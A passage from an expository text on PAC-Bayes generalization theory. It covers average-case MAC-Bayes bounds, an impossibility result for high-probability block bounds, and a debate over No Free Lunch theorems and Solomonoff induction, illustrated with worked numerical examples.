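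*A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) describes another way to include the data, using bounds that place a prior over whole sets of predictors, such as the set a network passes through during training. The prior still can't depend on the sample. The bounds contain a term for how much the set depends on the data, which the survey calls intractable for practical optimisers. Newer work replaces this term with an assumption that the set changes little when a few examples change.

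### Guarantees that hold on average

Grünwald and colleagues call a bound on the average over samples "MAC-Bayes", for "mean approximately correct". The block-sample bounds described earlier are of this kind. For losses between 0 and 1,

kl(average empirical risk, average risk) ≤ (1/n) × sum over blocks of average KL(P_j||P),

where P_j is the distribution of the learner's output given only block j.

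This can help with thresholds. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over an interval and the learner places its cut-off halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive example. The learner is deterministic, so the ordinary divergence is infinite. With blocks of one example, each divergence is finite for a suitable prior. Knowing one example changes the distribution of the midpoint much only if that example is one of the two next to the cut-off, which happens with probability about 2/n. The n divergences therefore add up to roughly a constant. The learner also makes no training errors, so its average risk is at most of order 1/n.

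This result depends on where the learner places its cut-off and how the inputs are distributed. If the learner placed its cut-off exactly on a training example, then, given that example, the output would equal it with positive probability, and the divergence would be infinite again. If the inputs were spread over many scales, the larger of the two neighbouring examples would almost determine the midpoint, and the sum of the divergences would grow with the number of scales. A learner also usually can't compute the block divergences, because they depend on the data distribution.

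Even when an average bound of this kind shrinks like 1/sqrt(n), a high-probability version can't always keep the log(1/delta) dependence and shrink faster than 1/log n. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* proves this with a learner that rarely fails, but fails badly when it does. Suppose n = 1,000 and there are 3n log n, or about 20,700, equally likely examples. The learner normally returns a predictor that never errs. With probability 1/(n log n), or about 1 in 6,900, the first block of its training sample falls in a rare set, and it returns a predictor that is right only on the examples in the other blocks. If the blocks are small, that predictor's risk exceeds its empirical risk by about 95 percentage points.

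The gap averaged over samples is only 0.014 percentage points, so a small bound on the average is correct. A high-probability bound of the form A + B log(1/delta) must also allow for the rare event. At delta = 1/6,900, log(1/delta) is 8.8, so if A is close to zero, B must be at least 0.11. As n grows, this required B falls only like 1/log n, whereas B in the ordinary linear bound is of order 1/n.

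The theorem applies when each block is a vanishing share of the sample. Using the divergences for the actual sample instead of their averages does not help, because on the rare samples they still add up only to order log n, which tends to zero when divided by n. The whole-sample divergence is about 4 per example on those samples, so the ordinary PAC-Bayes-kl bound is correctly close to 98%.

If the comparison function is never negative, the weaker conversion by Markov's inequality, described earlier, still works, with 1/delta in place of log(1/delta). An earlier impossibility result by Hrayr Harutyunyan and colleagues covered only blocks of a single example.

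### Where does a good prior come from?

Doubling the sample still requires a class with finite VC dimension or some other restriction. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) argue in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that every theory needs an assumption of this kind, and that explaining generalisation therefore requires a reason to prefer some predictors to others.

They start with a "No Free Lunch" theorem, which they prove by counting all the functions from a finite set of inputs to a finite set of labels. Among the functions that fit the training data, every label is equally common at every unseen input. A learner with a uniform prior over all functions therefore does no better than chance on unseen inputs. Past experience can't give the learner a reason to prefer some functions over others, because the same counting applies to a sequence of learning problems.

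In their example, inputs and labels are the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19. The data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x, which most people would guess, and f(x) = x + (x - 4)(x - 8)(x - 11) fit the data, but the second predicts 9 for an input of 0. Each function belongs to a different family of 361 functions with two free coefficients. Under a uniform prior over its family, each has a divergence of log 361 = 5.9, so the PAC-Bayes bounds are identical.

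Ebtekar and colleagues propose Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. Because a program's length depends on the programming language, they measure it on a computer that can access all the information the observer already has. They prove that on any data, the mixture's total log loss exceeds a rival predictor's by at most a small constant plus the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks. Compression bounds for neural networks similarly favour networks with short descriptions in practice, because they use a code fixed in advance.

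Nobody can compute the mixture, and the theorem only guarantees its performance relative to a rival, so both may predict badly. The theorem also covers only the log loss, whereas most PAC-Bayes bounds concern error rates. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the mixture predicts every bit wrongly, even though one of two fixed answers, always 0 or always 1, would be right at least half the time.

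Several philosophers and computer scientists, including Tom Sterkenburg, dispute that Solomonoff induction is the right standard. Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2024) replied differently to the No Free Lunch theorems, arguing that real datasets and neural networks share a preference for low complexity. Ebtekar and colleagues answer that this argument relies on past success, and that the counting result for sequences of problems rules out past success as a justification.

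PAC-Bayes offers a reply, because its bounds are valid whether or not anyone can justify the prior. Take a uniform prior over both families in the example, or 722 functions. With three examples and delta = 0.05, the kl bound for either function is 97%, which is worse than guessing. Now suppose f(x) = x is correct and we have 30 examples, drawn independently and uniformly. The cubic function is right on only 3 of the 19 inputs, so it almost certainly fails to fit all 30, and the bound for f(x) = x falls to 33%. The examples are then enough to choose between the two families without arguing about which is simpler. The prior must still give a good function enough weight, and new inputs must come from the same distribution as the examples.
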